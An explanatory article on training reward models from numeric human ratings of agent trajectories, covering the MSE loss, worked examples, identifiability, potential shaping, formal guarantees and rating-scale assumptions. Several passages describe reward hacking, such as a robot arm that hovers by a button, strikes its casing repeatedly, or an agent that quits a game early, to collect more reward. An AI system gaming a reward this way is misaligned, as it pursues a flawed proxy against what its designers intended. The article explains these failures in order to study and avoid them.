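# Learning a reward model from numeric human ratings of trajectories: the mean squared error loss and the effort of rating

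## What it means to learn a reward from rated trajectories

Learning a reward model from ratings is a way to train an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, when nobody has written down a formula for success at its task. A person watches a recording of the agent's behaviour and gives it a number, say 7 out of 10. Once enough recordings are rated, a learning program fits a function that predicts the ratings, and the agent trains on the rewards this function supplies. The method belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines this as learning in which people set the goal and refine it during training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs a designer to specify it in advance. Ratings are less common than choices between two outputs, the best-known form of feedback,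 which developers of large language models use.

### Why learn the reward at all

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where a reward function assigns a number to each thing the agent does. For a robot arm that has to reach for a button and press it, one obvious reward function gives 1 when the button goes down and 0 at all other times. This function is correct but nearly useless at the start, because an arm that moves at random almost never presses the button and so has little to learn from. A designer may then add a small reward for every moment the gripper spends near the button. But if a press ends the attempt, the arm may now collect the most reward by hovering beside the button without ever pressing it.

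Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. Designers enrich a sparse signal of success to make learning easier, but the enriched signal rewards behaviour that merely tends to accompany success, and the agent ends up with high reward for an outcome nobody wanted. This is usually called reward hacking. In one of their examples, an agent quits a game early because it loses points by staying in.

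The button is an easy case, since a sensor can detect the press. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the harder example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct that function. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, call reward design a bottleneck for practical uses of reinforcement learning. Practitioners often adjust the reward function informally until the behaviour looks acceptable, and mistakes occur even in toy problems with few enough states to list in a table. Even when a reward is hard to write down, people can recognise good behaviour when they see it.

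A person could also demonstrate the task and let a program infer the reward from the demonstration. This only works if a person can perform the task, and Christiano and colleagues give robots with many joints and very non-human bodies as cases where it fails. It is also impractical for a person to reward the agent at every step, because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and a robot arm that receives ten commands a second goes through 200 steps in a twenty-second attempt. With a learned reward function, the work becomes manageable because the person judges only a small sample of behaviour and the function uses those judgements to predict rewards for the rest. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

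### The terms

At each step the arm is in some *state*, which includes the angles of its joints and the positions of gripper and button, and it takes an *action*, a command to its motors. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that the agent produces, here one attempt at the button. A *segment* is a short excerpt from it, such as the second in which the gripper closes in. The *step reward* $r(s,a)$ is the number that a reward function gives to one state and action. The *return* is the sum of the step rewards along the trajectory:

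$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $H$ is its number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Suppose a trajectory has three steps, with rewards of 1, 2 and 4. The return is 7 without discounting ($\gamma=1$) and $1+1.8+3.24=6.04$ with $\gamma=0.9$.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may assign each state a single action or a probability for each action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all random outcomes, including the starting position.

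All of this assumes a reward function. Where there is none, Kharyal and colleagues keep the states, actions, discount factor and environment dynamics, and replace the reward with a set of rated trajectories. From these a program learns a *reward model*, usually a neural network, that predicts a step reward for any state and action. Adding up the predictions gives a predicted return. A teacher who gives the arm a 7 has rated the whole attempt, so the model has to learn how much each step contributed. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off in which longer excerpts give the person more context but make it harder to assign credit to particular steps.

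The *teacher* is the source of the feedback, and in much of the research it is a program. When a benchmark task already has a reward function, researchers can hide that function from the agent and have a program convert true returns into ratings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) divided the range of returns into ten equal bins, rated from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest. Experiments with simulated teachers are good evidence about algorithms but poor evidence about people, because a simulated teacher never tires or changes its standards unless researchers add errors on purpose.

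A *rating* is a number that a teacher gives to one trajectory or segment seen on its own. The scale varies. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) allow two ordered classes ("bad" and "good") or more, and Metz and colleagues use the whole numbers from 1 to 10.

### The training loop

Applied to the arm, training runs as a cycle:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories. Early on, most of them show an arm that flails.
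2. The program picks some trajectories or segments, and the teacher watches each one and rates it.
3. The program fits the reward model to the ratings gathered so far, so that each predicted return comes close to the teacher's number, with the squared difference as the measure of error.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the model's step rewards. The teacher has no part in this.
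5. The new policy produces new trajectories, and the teacher rates some of those.

The agent can act, people can judge its behavior, and the reward model can be fitted, all at the same time. Christiano and colleagues did this with human comparisons instead of ratings, so the agent kept training while people were still judging clips.

Rating, model fitting and policy training are repeated because a reward model can be wrong about behaviour it hasn't seen. If every early attempt ended far from the button, the model may assign a high reward to anything close to it, including a blow to the casing, and the policy will then learn to hit the casing. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) met this problem on real robot arms in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, and called such errors "delusions". Annotators labelled some of the episodes in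 which the error appeared, and the team refitted the model and trained a new policy. They typically did this two or three times for each task before the predictions were satisfactory. A drawback of this repetition is that the policy trains on rewards that keep changing.

Some studies leave out the later rounds. Metz and colleagues collected 10,000 segments from agents at different stages of training, fitted the reward model once, and then trained the policy on it. This offline setting needs stored segments that already cover the behaviour the new policy will show.

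The teacher's time is scarce, so the choice of which trajectories to show also matters. In their simulations, White and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked for a rating of the segment on which the models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues had tried the same idea for choosing pairs and found that it made the results worse on some tasks. Kharyal and colleagues used a simpler rule. They kept the 50 most recent trajectories, chose a share from those with high predicted returns and the rest from those with lower ones, and asked for feedback more often early in training.

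### Ratings and their nearest relatives

People can judge an agent in other ways, and some of these also produce numbers. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the oldest relevant case, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). The trainer watches the agent live and reacts to single actions with any signal that a program can turn into a number, from a button press to a spoken "good" or "bad". (Kharyal and colleagues describe the signals as binary, which is narrower than the original.) The program learns to predict the trainer's number for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

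TAMER differs from the loop above in that last step, because its agent never adds the predictions up into a return. Knox and Stone reason that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered where it leads. For example, if the arm must first draw back to get round an obstacle, the trainer approves even though the gripper is now farther from the button, because the detour will let the arm reach it. Summing such approvals over the whole attempt would count that later benefit again. A rating of a finished trajectory instead stands for a total, which the reward model divides among the steps and which the policy is trained to increase.

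An agent can learn quickly from feedback on single actions. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) trained an agent this way to play Tetris. It cleared about 66 lines by its third game, when most of the programs they compared it with, which learned without a trainer, had cleared none. The agent then stopped improving, while the best of those programs eventually cleared more than 500,000 lines after 3,000 games. The trainer must also keep up with the agent, which a teacher rating a recording does not have to do. Knox and Stone judged that a person can label each step when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. For faster tasks, they had to divide the credit from a late reaction among the recent steps.

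Reward sketching, the method of Cabi and colleagues, also uses recordings but collects far more numbers. The annotator moves back and forth through a video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how far the task has progressed. For the arm, the curve would rise as the gripper nears the button, dip if it drifts away, and enter a reserved zone at the top when the button goes down. One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The reward model gets a value for each moment, rather than a single rating for the whole trajectory. But the task needs a visible direction of progress. Cabi and colleagues say that walking, which repeats the same cycle, and tasks in which speed matters are hard to sketch. They also did not fit the heights of the curves directly, because annotators agreed well on which moments were better but much less on the overall scale.

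In a *comparison*, the teacher sees two trajectories and says which is better, without giving a number. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one to two seconds, the teacher could also call them equally good or impossible to compare, and answers took three to five seconds on average. Because the judgement is purely relative, a teacher who sees the arm miss the button in both clips can prefer the nearer miss but, as White and colleagues object, cannot say that both attempts were bad.

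Ratings of 7 and 4 contain that missing judgement and also imply a comparison, but no single comparison yields a 7 or a 4. Still, ratings can lose information that a comparison keeps, because a teacher who gives two attempts the same 7 might prefer one of them if asked. In a comparison, each trajectory also serves as the reference for the other. Someone who rates has to remember their standard from one trajectory to the next, which Kaufmann and colleagues see as a heavy demand on the teacher's consistency.

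A graded comparison falls between the two. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), the teacher sees two trajectories and sets a slider between −1, a strong preference for one, and 1, a strong preference for the other, with 0 for no preference. If the slider has only three positions, it becomes an ordinary comparison with the option of a tie. The teacher's number measures the gap between the two trajectories and not the quality of either, so it is not a rating, though it is easy to mistake for one. For example, a teacher could set the slider to 0 for two perfect presses or for two hopeless misses.

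The argument for ratings is that a rating carries more information than a comparison, which conveys at most one bit when the teacher must choose one of two trajectories. Many researchers object that a precise rating is harder to give than a comparison, but user studies only partly support this.

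## Fitting step rewards to ratings by mean squared error

To divide each rating among the steps of its trajectory, the program searches for step rewards that add up to the teacher's ratings. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$ be the trajectories and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ the numbers the teacher gave them. With $\hat r$ for the reward model, the predicted return is

$$\hat G(\sigma_i)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

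The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared gap between ratings and predicted returns:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i-\hat G(\sigma_i)\bigr)^2$$

If the teacher rates the arm's attempt 7 and the predicted step rewards add up to 5, the attempt contributes 4 to the sum. A predicted total of 3 would contribute 16, so a gap twice as large counts four times as much. Training adjusts the reward model until $L$ stops falling.

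### The average rating as the target

Suppose a teacher rates the same attempt three times, without noticing, and gives it 8, 5 and 8. The reward model can only make one prediction $g$ for this attempt. The error is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\bigl[(8-g)+(5-g)+(8-g)\bigr]=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g=7$$

The best prediction is the average rating, 7, even though the teacher never gave a 7. (If the loss were the absolute gap, the best prediction would be the middle rating, 8.) At $g=7$ the MSE is 2, and no prediction can bring it lower because the three ratings differ. In general, the MSE equals the variance of the ratings plus the squared distance between their average and the prediction. A loss that stops falling well above zero may therefore mean that the ratings are noisy, not that training failed.

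Teachers rarely rate one attempt three times, but the same rule applies when similar steps recur in many trajectories. Ratings that are too high pull the step rewards up, ratings that are too low pull them down, and with enough ratings the errors largely cancel. *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Makarov, Cavalcante Siebert and Mone, tested this with simulated teachers on a pendulum-balancing task. A few queries were enough for good performance when the ratings were exact. Noise made the results worse when there were few queries, but the agent still reached expert level with 100 or 200. Averaging only removes errors that go in both directions. If a teacher always marks slow attempts down by a point, the fitted rewards will reproduce that bias.

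There is also a probabilistic reason for squaring the gaps. Assume that each rating is the true return plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation $s$ for every trajectory. The probability density of all $N$ ratings is then a product of $N$ Gaussian densities, and its negative logarithm is

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i-\hat G(\sigma_i)\bigr)^2+N\log\bigl(s\sqrt{2\pi}\bigr)$$

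The second term does not depend on the step rewards, and the first is the sum of squared gaps times a constant. The step rewards with the lowest MSE are therefore the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning they make the observed ratings most probable.

Plain MSE gives every attempt the same weight, which matches maximum likelihood only if the teacher's errors have the same variance for every attempt. If the errors were twice as large for long attempts as for short ones, maximum likelihood would give a long attempt a quarter of the weight of a short one. The Gaussian shape is also only an approximation when ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 10, because a teacher who misjudges a perfect press can only rate it too low. Without the Gaussian assumption, minimizing MSE still estimates the average rating, but the result is no longer the maximum likelihood estimate.

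Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, write out this Gaussian likelihood and let the program learn the variance. Their reward model trains on two losses at once, one for predicting the rating class and one for the squared gap between the predicted return and a target that they compute from the rating. They weight the squared gap as follows:

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda^2}\bigl(y-\hat G(\sigma)\bigr)^2+\log\lambda$$

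For a given average squared gap, this expression is smallest when $\lambda^2$ equals that average. A poor fit therefore raises $\lambda$, which reduces the weight of the squared gap relative to the other loss. On six simulated control tasks with 2,000 synthetic ratings per configuration, the combination did better than either loss alone in all but a few settings. This supports the weighting as an engineering choice, but it isn't evidence that people's errors are Gaussian, because a program generated the ratings from reward boundaries the researchers set by hand.

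### How one number reaches every step

A neural network lowers the loss by gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For the predicted reward of step $t$ in trajectory $\sigma_i$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s_t,a_t)}=-\frac{2}{N}\,\gamma^{t}\,\bigl(y_i-\hat G(\sigma_i)\bigr)$$

when the step occurs only once in the data. If it occurs several times, the contributions add up. Apart from the discount $\gamma^t$, nothing in this formula depends on what happened at step $t$. Without discounting, every step of the trajectory receives the same gradient. If the teacher gives an attempt 7 and the prediction is 5, the predicted reward rises equally for the step in which the gripper nears the button and for the step in which it hits the casing.

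Discounting makes the gradients differ, but only by time step. In an attempt of 200 steps with $\gamma=0.99$, the gradient for the last step is about 0.14 times the gradient for the first. This is awkward for the arm because its decisive step, the press, comes last. The press also counts for less in the predicted return, so the model has to give it a larger reward to fit the same difference in rating.

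A single rating therefore cannot separate good steps from bad ones, so the model has to learn the difference from contrasts between trajectories. If collisions are common in trajectories that the model rates too high and rare in those it rates too low, training lowers the collision reward more than it raises it. In a neural network, steps with similar representations also share parameters, so a contrast between two trajectories changes the predicted rewards of similar steps in all the others.

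### A worked example with progress and collisions

Suppose each step is either a progress step, in which the gripper moves closer to the button, or a collision, in which it hits the casing. The teacher rates three attempts of four steps each, with zero, one and two collisions. Let $p$ be the reward for a progress step and $c$ the reward for a collision. Without discounting, the predicted returns are $4p$, $3p+c$ and $2p+2c$.

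| Progress steps | Collisions | Rating | Predicted return after the fit | Rating minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 7.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5.67 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.67 | 0.33 |

The loss is

$$L=\tfrac13\bigl[(8-4p)^2+(5-3p-c)^2+(4-2p-2c)^2\bigr]$$

Setting its derivatives with respect to $p$ and $c$ to zero gives two equations:

$$29p+7c=55,\qquad 7p+5c=13$$

Multiplying the first equation by 5 and the second by 7, then subtracting, gives $96p=184$, so $p\approx1.92$. The second equation then gives $c\approx-0.08$. The squared gaps are 0.11, 0.44 and 0.11, so the MSE is 0.22, their average.

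The error cannot reach zero because the model adds up fixed step rewards, so each collision that replaces a progress step lowers the predicted return by the same amount, $p-c$. The ratings fall by 3 for the first collision and by 1 for the second, and the least squares fit gives $p-c=2$. The teacher may have rated the second attempt too harshly. It is also possible that the first collision matters more than the second, in which case no sum of fixed step rewards can match the teacher's judgement. Three ratings are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

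A collision lowers an attempt's total reward by 2 points, even though its own reward $c$ is only −0.08, because every attempt has four steps and a collision always replaces a progress step. How much of that drop comes from $c$ depends on where the teacher's scale has its zero. If the teacher rated every attempt two points higher, $c$ would be +0.42.

Gradient descent can reach this solution from rewards of zero with a learning rate of 0.01. All three predictions start too low, so the first update raises both rewards, $p$ to 0.37 and $c$ to 0.09. The model now rewards collisions because they occurred in attempts that received positive ratings. The collision reward climbs to about 0.32 after eleven updates, then declines as the progress reward accounts for more of the ratings. It turns negative only after about 90 updates, so a program that stopped after twenty would still reward hitting the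 casing. At the minimum, the remaining gaps cancel for each kind of step. The sums are $4(0.33)+3(-0.67)+2(0.33)$ for progress steps and $1(-0.67)+2(0.33)$ for collisions, both zero up to rounding.

### What ratings cannot identify

If the teacher had rated only the second attempt, every pair of rewards with $3p+c=5$ would fit perfectly, such as $p=1.5$ and $c=0.5$, or $p=2$ and $c=-1$. Rating another attempt with six progress steps and two collisions would not help, because it would only double the equation. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) gives the general condition for rewards that are a weighted sum of $k$ features. The weights have a unique solution only if the data include at least $k$ linearly independent trajectories, meaning that none of these trajectories has feature totals that are a linear combination of the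 others'.

Some ambiguities remain however many ratings the teacher gives. Suppose the button sits under a lid, and in every rated attempt the arm opens the lid and later closes it. Because openings and closings always occur in equal numbers, the ratings determine only their combined value. If a pair is worth 3 points, the model may give 3 to opening and 0 to closing, or 1.5 to each, or 10 to opening and −7 to closing. If the model stores one reward for each kind of step and starts from zero, gradient descent divides the 3 points equally, because both rewards receive the same gradients. The ratings contain no evidence for this equal split. The split matters once a new policy can do one without the other. With 10 for opening and −7 for closing, the arm gets the most reward by leaving the lid open.

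Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains under ideal conditions. They assume that the learner knows the exact return of every trajectory that can occur from a starting state. Even then, many reward functions fit. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add the following term to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

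$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This is known as potential shaping. Over a trajectory of $n$ steps, nearly all of the added terms cancel, since each intermediate state contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the start and end, the return does not change, so no rating of a complete trajectory can reveal the difference.

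For example, suppose the arm moves from its starting position to a position near the button, then presses the button, which ends the attempt. The true rewards are 0 for the approach and 6 for the press, without discounting. If the position near the button has a potential of 4, the rewards become 4 for the approach and 2 for the press. If its potential is −10, they become −10 and 16. The return is 6 in all three cases.

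This ambiguity is harmless for training in the same environment. When the potential is zero at the start, shaping does not change the expected return of any policy, so it does not change how the policies rank. Unlike a bonus for every moment near the button, shaping adds the 4 points when the arm reaches the position, adds nothing while it stays there, and subtracts the 4 points if it backs away.

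Adding 7 to the reward for opening the lid and subtracting 7 from the reward for closing it is also potential shaping, with a potential of 7 while the lid is open. This ambiguity is harmless if the environment makes it impossible to end an attempt with the lid open, but it can cause problems if the arm could leave the lid open and never did so in the rated attempts. The result of Skalse and colleagues assumes that the returns of all possible trajectories are known, so a finite sample leaves more reward functions possible than their theorem does.

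The ratings also leave the reward undetermined for any step that the agent cannot reach from a starting state, which matters if someone reuses the reward model in a different environment. The cancellation at the end depends on how the trajectory ends. In the setting of Skalse and colleagues, a trajectory either reaches a terminal state, where the potential is zero by definition, or continues forever, in which case discounting shrinks the last term to zero. If a time limit cuts a trajectory off before it reaches a terminal state, the last term remains and changes the return.

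Rating segments makes use of this. If the teacher rates only the approach, the true reward predicts 0 and the shaped reward predicts 4, so one accurate rating can tell them apart. A segment that stops while the lid is open contains an opening without a closing, so it also separates the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that in the ideal case, where the learner knows the return of every possible segment, the reward of every step that can occur is fully determined, because a segment may be a single step, whose return is its reward.

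Teachers normally rate segments longer than a single step, and these also help if their endpoints vary. Without discounting, the exact return of a segment from state $s$ to state $s'$ determines the difference between the potentials of the two states. If a chain of such segments connects a state to the start, where the potential is zero, it also determines that state's potential. Segments that all run between the same two states determine only one difference and leave the potentials of the states in between undetermined. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work the case where segments have a minimum or maximum length, as they do in practice.

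Segments help in this way only if the teacher rates just what happens within the clip. If the teacher gives the approach a 4 because it will make the press possible, the rating includes the potential, and the fit will recover the shaped reward.

### Guarantees for scored trajectories

Several researchers have proved guarantees on how close the fitted reward, or the policy trained on it, comes to the best possible. Their proofs all assume that the score is the sum of hidden step rewards plus some error, and that the reward is either a weighted sum of known features or a table with one entry for each state and action. The progress and collision example satisfies the second assumption, with the numbers of progress steps and collisions as its features. A neural network generally does not, so none of these guarantees applies directly to it.

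El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from inverse reinforcement learning, the name for inferring a reward from good demonstrations. They replace the demonstrations by trajectories of any quality, each with a score from an expert. Let $x_i$ be the list of discounted feature totals of trajectory $i$. The least-squares weights are then

$$\hat\theta=\Bigl(\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_i x_i y_i$$

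In the worked example, the matrix in brackets contains the coefficients 29, 7, 7 and 5 of the two equations. The formula works only if this matrix has an inverse, and it has none when two features always occur in equal numbers. In that case, El Asri and colleagues suggest regularisation, which penalises large weights and so selects one of the many solutions that fit.

Their guarantee holds for independently drawn trajectories and for errors that average zero and rarely take extreme values. The errors need not be Gaussian, and any bounded error with mean zero qualifies. With $d$ features and $n$ scored trajectories, the expected squared error of the learned reward is then at most of the order

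$$\frac{\lambda_M}{\lambda_m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

with high probability, where $\sigma$ here measures the size of the scoring errors. Twice as many scores halve the bound, and twice as many features double it. The number $\lambda_m$ measures how well the trajectories separate the features. It is zero for features that always occur together in equal numbers, and close to zero for features that almost always do, which makes the bound very large. A second result extends the bound to the policy and multiplies it by, among other things, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. This factor is 100 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 for $\gamma=0.99$, so for tasks with a long horizon the guarantee is weak unless there are very many scores.

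El Asri and colleagues tested the method on 50 randomly generated problems with 100 states each. A program scored random trajectories from their true returns, added noise with a standard deviation of 1 on a range of 0 to 10, and rounded to whole numbers. As the number of trajectories rose from 100 to 1,000, the policies approached the optimum. The method was also compared with two that learn from demonstrations. With 300 trajectories, one of these matched the score-based method only if the demonstrator acted optimally in about 60% of the states, and the other needed about 40%. With 500 trajectories, these thresholds rose to about 80% and 55%. Scores are thus most useful when the available behaviour is poor, as it is early in the training of a robot arm.

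Their second test used a telephone-style system that schedules appointments by speech. Real users had rated 1,734 dialogues from 1 to 10, and the researchers trained a statistical model on these ratings to score new, simulated dialogues. With 1,500 simulated dialogues, the learned policy achieved an average score of 8.45, compared with 8.27 for a hand-written policy. It shortened the dialogues from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but the measure of how well the chosen appointment suited both sides fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The statistical model supplied the scores for both training and evaluation, so the gain shows that the fit found what scores well under that model, but not whether real users would have liked the shorter dialogues better.

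Burchfiel and colleagues study essentially the same algorithm under its earlier name, distance minimisation, but make no assumption about where the trajectories come from. They therefore cannot say how many scores are enough, and instead bound how much return the learned policy loses, given the errors after fitting. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in any score and $\varepsilon$ the largest gap between a score and its prediction. If the average feature totals of the truly best policy and of the learned policy are each a weighted average of the scored trajectories' feature totals, then the learned policy's return is at most $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$ below the best.

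In the worked example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.67, so if no rating is more than one point off, the learned policy loses at most 3.33 points. This is a weak guarantee, because the ratings only range from 4 to 8. The condition on mixtures also excludes much of what training is supposed to achieve. The bound covers a policy that averages 3.5 progress steps and 0.5 collisions, which is halfway between the first two attempts, but a policy that makes eight progress steps without a collision lies outside the range. For that second policy alone, a more general version of the theorem allows an error of $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$ in the predicted return. This is twice the error allowed inside the range, because the policy's totals are twice those of the first attempt. Nobody can check the condition for the best policy, because that policy is unknown.

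Burchfiel and colleagues divided a satellite image into 1,350 squares and gave each a reward, from 10 for road to −10 for trees. A program scored random routes, and the researchers divided the learned policy's value by the best policy's value. When they rounded the scores to only five levels, 30 routes gave a fraction above 0.8. When random errors changed each score by up to 100%, nine routes still gave almost 0.8. These fractions make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers first subtracted the lowest reward from all the others to avoid negative values. That puts road at 20 and bare dirt at 10, so a policy that never leaves the dirt would reach half the value of one that stays on the road.

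The same experiments also tested a case with too few trajectories, using 30 routes and about 63,000 image features. The matrix then has no inverse, and infinitely many weightings fit the scores perfectly. The researchers used the lasso, a form of regularisation that sets most weights to zero, and reached a fraction above 0.88 with exact scores. Performance remained good with moderate errors in the scores and dropped noticeably with larger ones. The lasso works here because it assumes that few features matter. If that assumption is wrong, the lasso still returns one solution and does not show that others fit equally well.

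It would be better to produce trajectories with the missing mixtures and have the teacher score those, but producing them is hard in general. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy whose average feature totals match a chosen target is strongly NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all cases efficiently.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, instead let the agent collect informative trajectories while it learns. After each attempt, the agent sees which states and actions it went through and receives one number, the sum of the step rewards. It counts how often each combination of state and action occurred and fits the rewards to the totals by least squares, with a small penalty for large reward estimates. The researchers' bound on the error is tight only for combinations of steps that past attempts have separated well.

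The agent can use this uncertainty to decide what to try. In one algorithm, it follows the policy with the highest plausible return given the data. This gives the better guarantee, but the computation is intractable in general. A second algorithm uses Thompson sampling, adding random noise to the fitted rewards before computing the policy. The noise is larger where the data constrain the rewards less, so poorly understood behaviour sometimes gets a high estimated reward and the agent tries it. This provides the contrasts needed to fit the rewards, and the computation is manageable.

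The guarantees limit regret, the total return that the agent loses over $K$ attempts compared with the best policy. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and attempts of $H$ steps, the regret of the first algorithm is at most $SAH\sqrt{K}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With Thompson sampling, the bound rises to $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$. If the agent must also learn how its actions change the state, the bound is $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$, provided that $SA$ is at least $H$. Each bound grows with $\sqrt{K}$, so the bound on average regret per attempt halves when $K$ quadruples.

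Efroni and colleagues also consider adjusting the policy directly by each attempt's total score, without a reward model. They argue that this fails when good behaviour is hard to find, because the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of an attempt. Estimating step rewards avoids this problem because every attempt that includes a given step provides evidence about that step's reward.

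These bounds are discouraging for human teachers, however. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, so an agent can lose at most $H$ per attempt, or $KH$ over $K$ attempts. Even the best of the three bounds only improves on this when $K$ exceeds $(SA)^2$. With 100 states and five actions, that is 250,000 scored attempts. The bounds describe the worst case, and real tasks may need far fewer scores, especially when similar states share features. The setting is also easier than learning from a human teacher, because the score is always the exact sum of the step rewards and all the randomness comes from the environment.

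## What the number on the scale has to mean

A human teacher's score for an attempt equals the sum of its step rewards only under four conditions. Equal gaps on the scale must mean equal differences in value. The position of the scale's zero must not matter. The teacher must judge an attempt by adding up the value of its steps. The teacher must also give an attempt the same rating however well the agent has done so far. Collecting more ratings of the same kind averages out random errors, but not the errors caused by violating these conditions.

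### Equal gaps

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Places in a race are ordinal, since the runner-up may finish a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal gaps between numbers also mean equal differences in what is measured. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

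Squared error treats ratings as an interval scale. If a teacher gives three attempts a 3, a 5 and a 7, the loss is zero only if the predicted returns are also two points apart. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, doubt that people use numbers this way, because a teacher may perceive the step from 5 to 7 as different from the step from 3 to 5. They raise this as a caution but did not measure it.

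Suppose there are two kinds of useful step, $a$ with a true value of 1 and $b$ with a true value of 3. The teacher rates a clip with no useful steps 0, a clip with one $a$ 2, and a clip with one $b$ 4. The order is right, but the teacher has compressed the scale, because true differences of 1 and 2 have both become two points. Rewards of 2 for $a$ and 4 for $b$ reproduce all three ratings, so the MSE is zero. If the agent must then choose between an attempt with five $a$ steps and one with two $b$ steps, the model predicts returns of 10 and 8, although the true values are 5 and 6. The agent therefore picks the worse attempt, and the zero MSE gives no indication of the problem.

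The mistake becomes visible if the teacher also rates the two longer attempts. Say they get a 5 and a 6, which again puts them in the right order:

| Attempt | True value | Rating | Prediction from the first three ratings | Prediction from all five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One $a$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.04 |
| One $b$ | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Five $a$ | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.19 |
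| Two $b$ | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.40 |

The MSE rises from 0 to 0.35, but the predictions are now in the right order. Unequal gaps therefore do less damage when the rated attempts resemble those the agent will have to choose between. This is another reason to keep collecting ratings as the policy improves.

Better coverage does not solve the problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one policy always produces attempts worth 3, and another produces attempts worth 8 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy is better, with an average of 4. But if the teacher rates attempts worth 0, 3 and 8 as 0, 4 and 7, the second policy's average rating is only 3.5, while the first policy's is 4. Even a model that predicted every rating perfectly would make the agent too cautious. One could also use this example to test whether the gaps between ratings are equal, because a teacher who gives these ratings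 but prefers the second policy is not using the numbers as an interval scale.

Experiments with simulated teachers provide little evidence about whether the gaps between human ratings are equal, because the simulated ratings usually have equal gaps by design, as with the ten equal bins Metz and colleagues used. Some losses use only the order of the ratings, so they don't need equal gaps.

### Where the scale has its zero

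An interval scale has no natural zero, so a rating of 0 need not mean that an attempt was worth nothing, just as 0 °C does not mean an absence of heat. In the example with progress steps and collisions, adding two points to every rating raises both rewards by half a point, because the fit spreads the two points over four steps. The collision reward becomes +0.42 and the progress reward becomes 2.42. If all future attempts also have four steps, every return rises by 2 and the ranking of the policies stays the same.

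This changes when the agent can influence how long an attempt lasts. Suppose the attempt ends when the arm presses the button, which takes four progress steps, and the arm could first hit the casing 20 times. With the original rewards, the direct attempt earns 7.67 and the attempt that hits the casing first earns 6.00. With the raised rewards, they earn 9.67 and 18.00. The arm now gets the most reward by hitting the casing for as long as possible, because each step includes half a point due only to the teacher's choice of scale.

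Low ratings have the opposite effect. If the teacher had subtracted ten points from every rating, a progress step would be worth −0.58 and a direct press would total −2.33. An arm that could trip a safety stop after one progress step would then score higher by doing so. The agent that Kaufmann and colleagues mention left its game early for the same reason.

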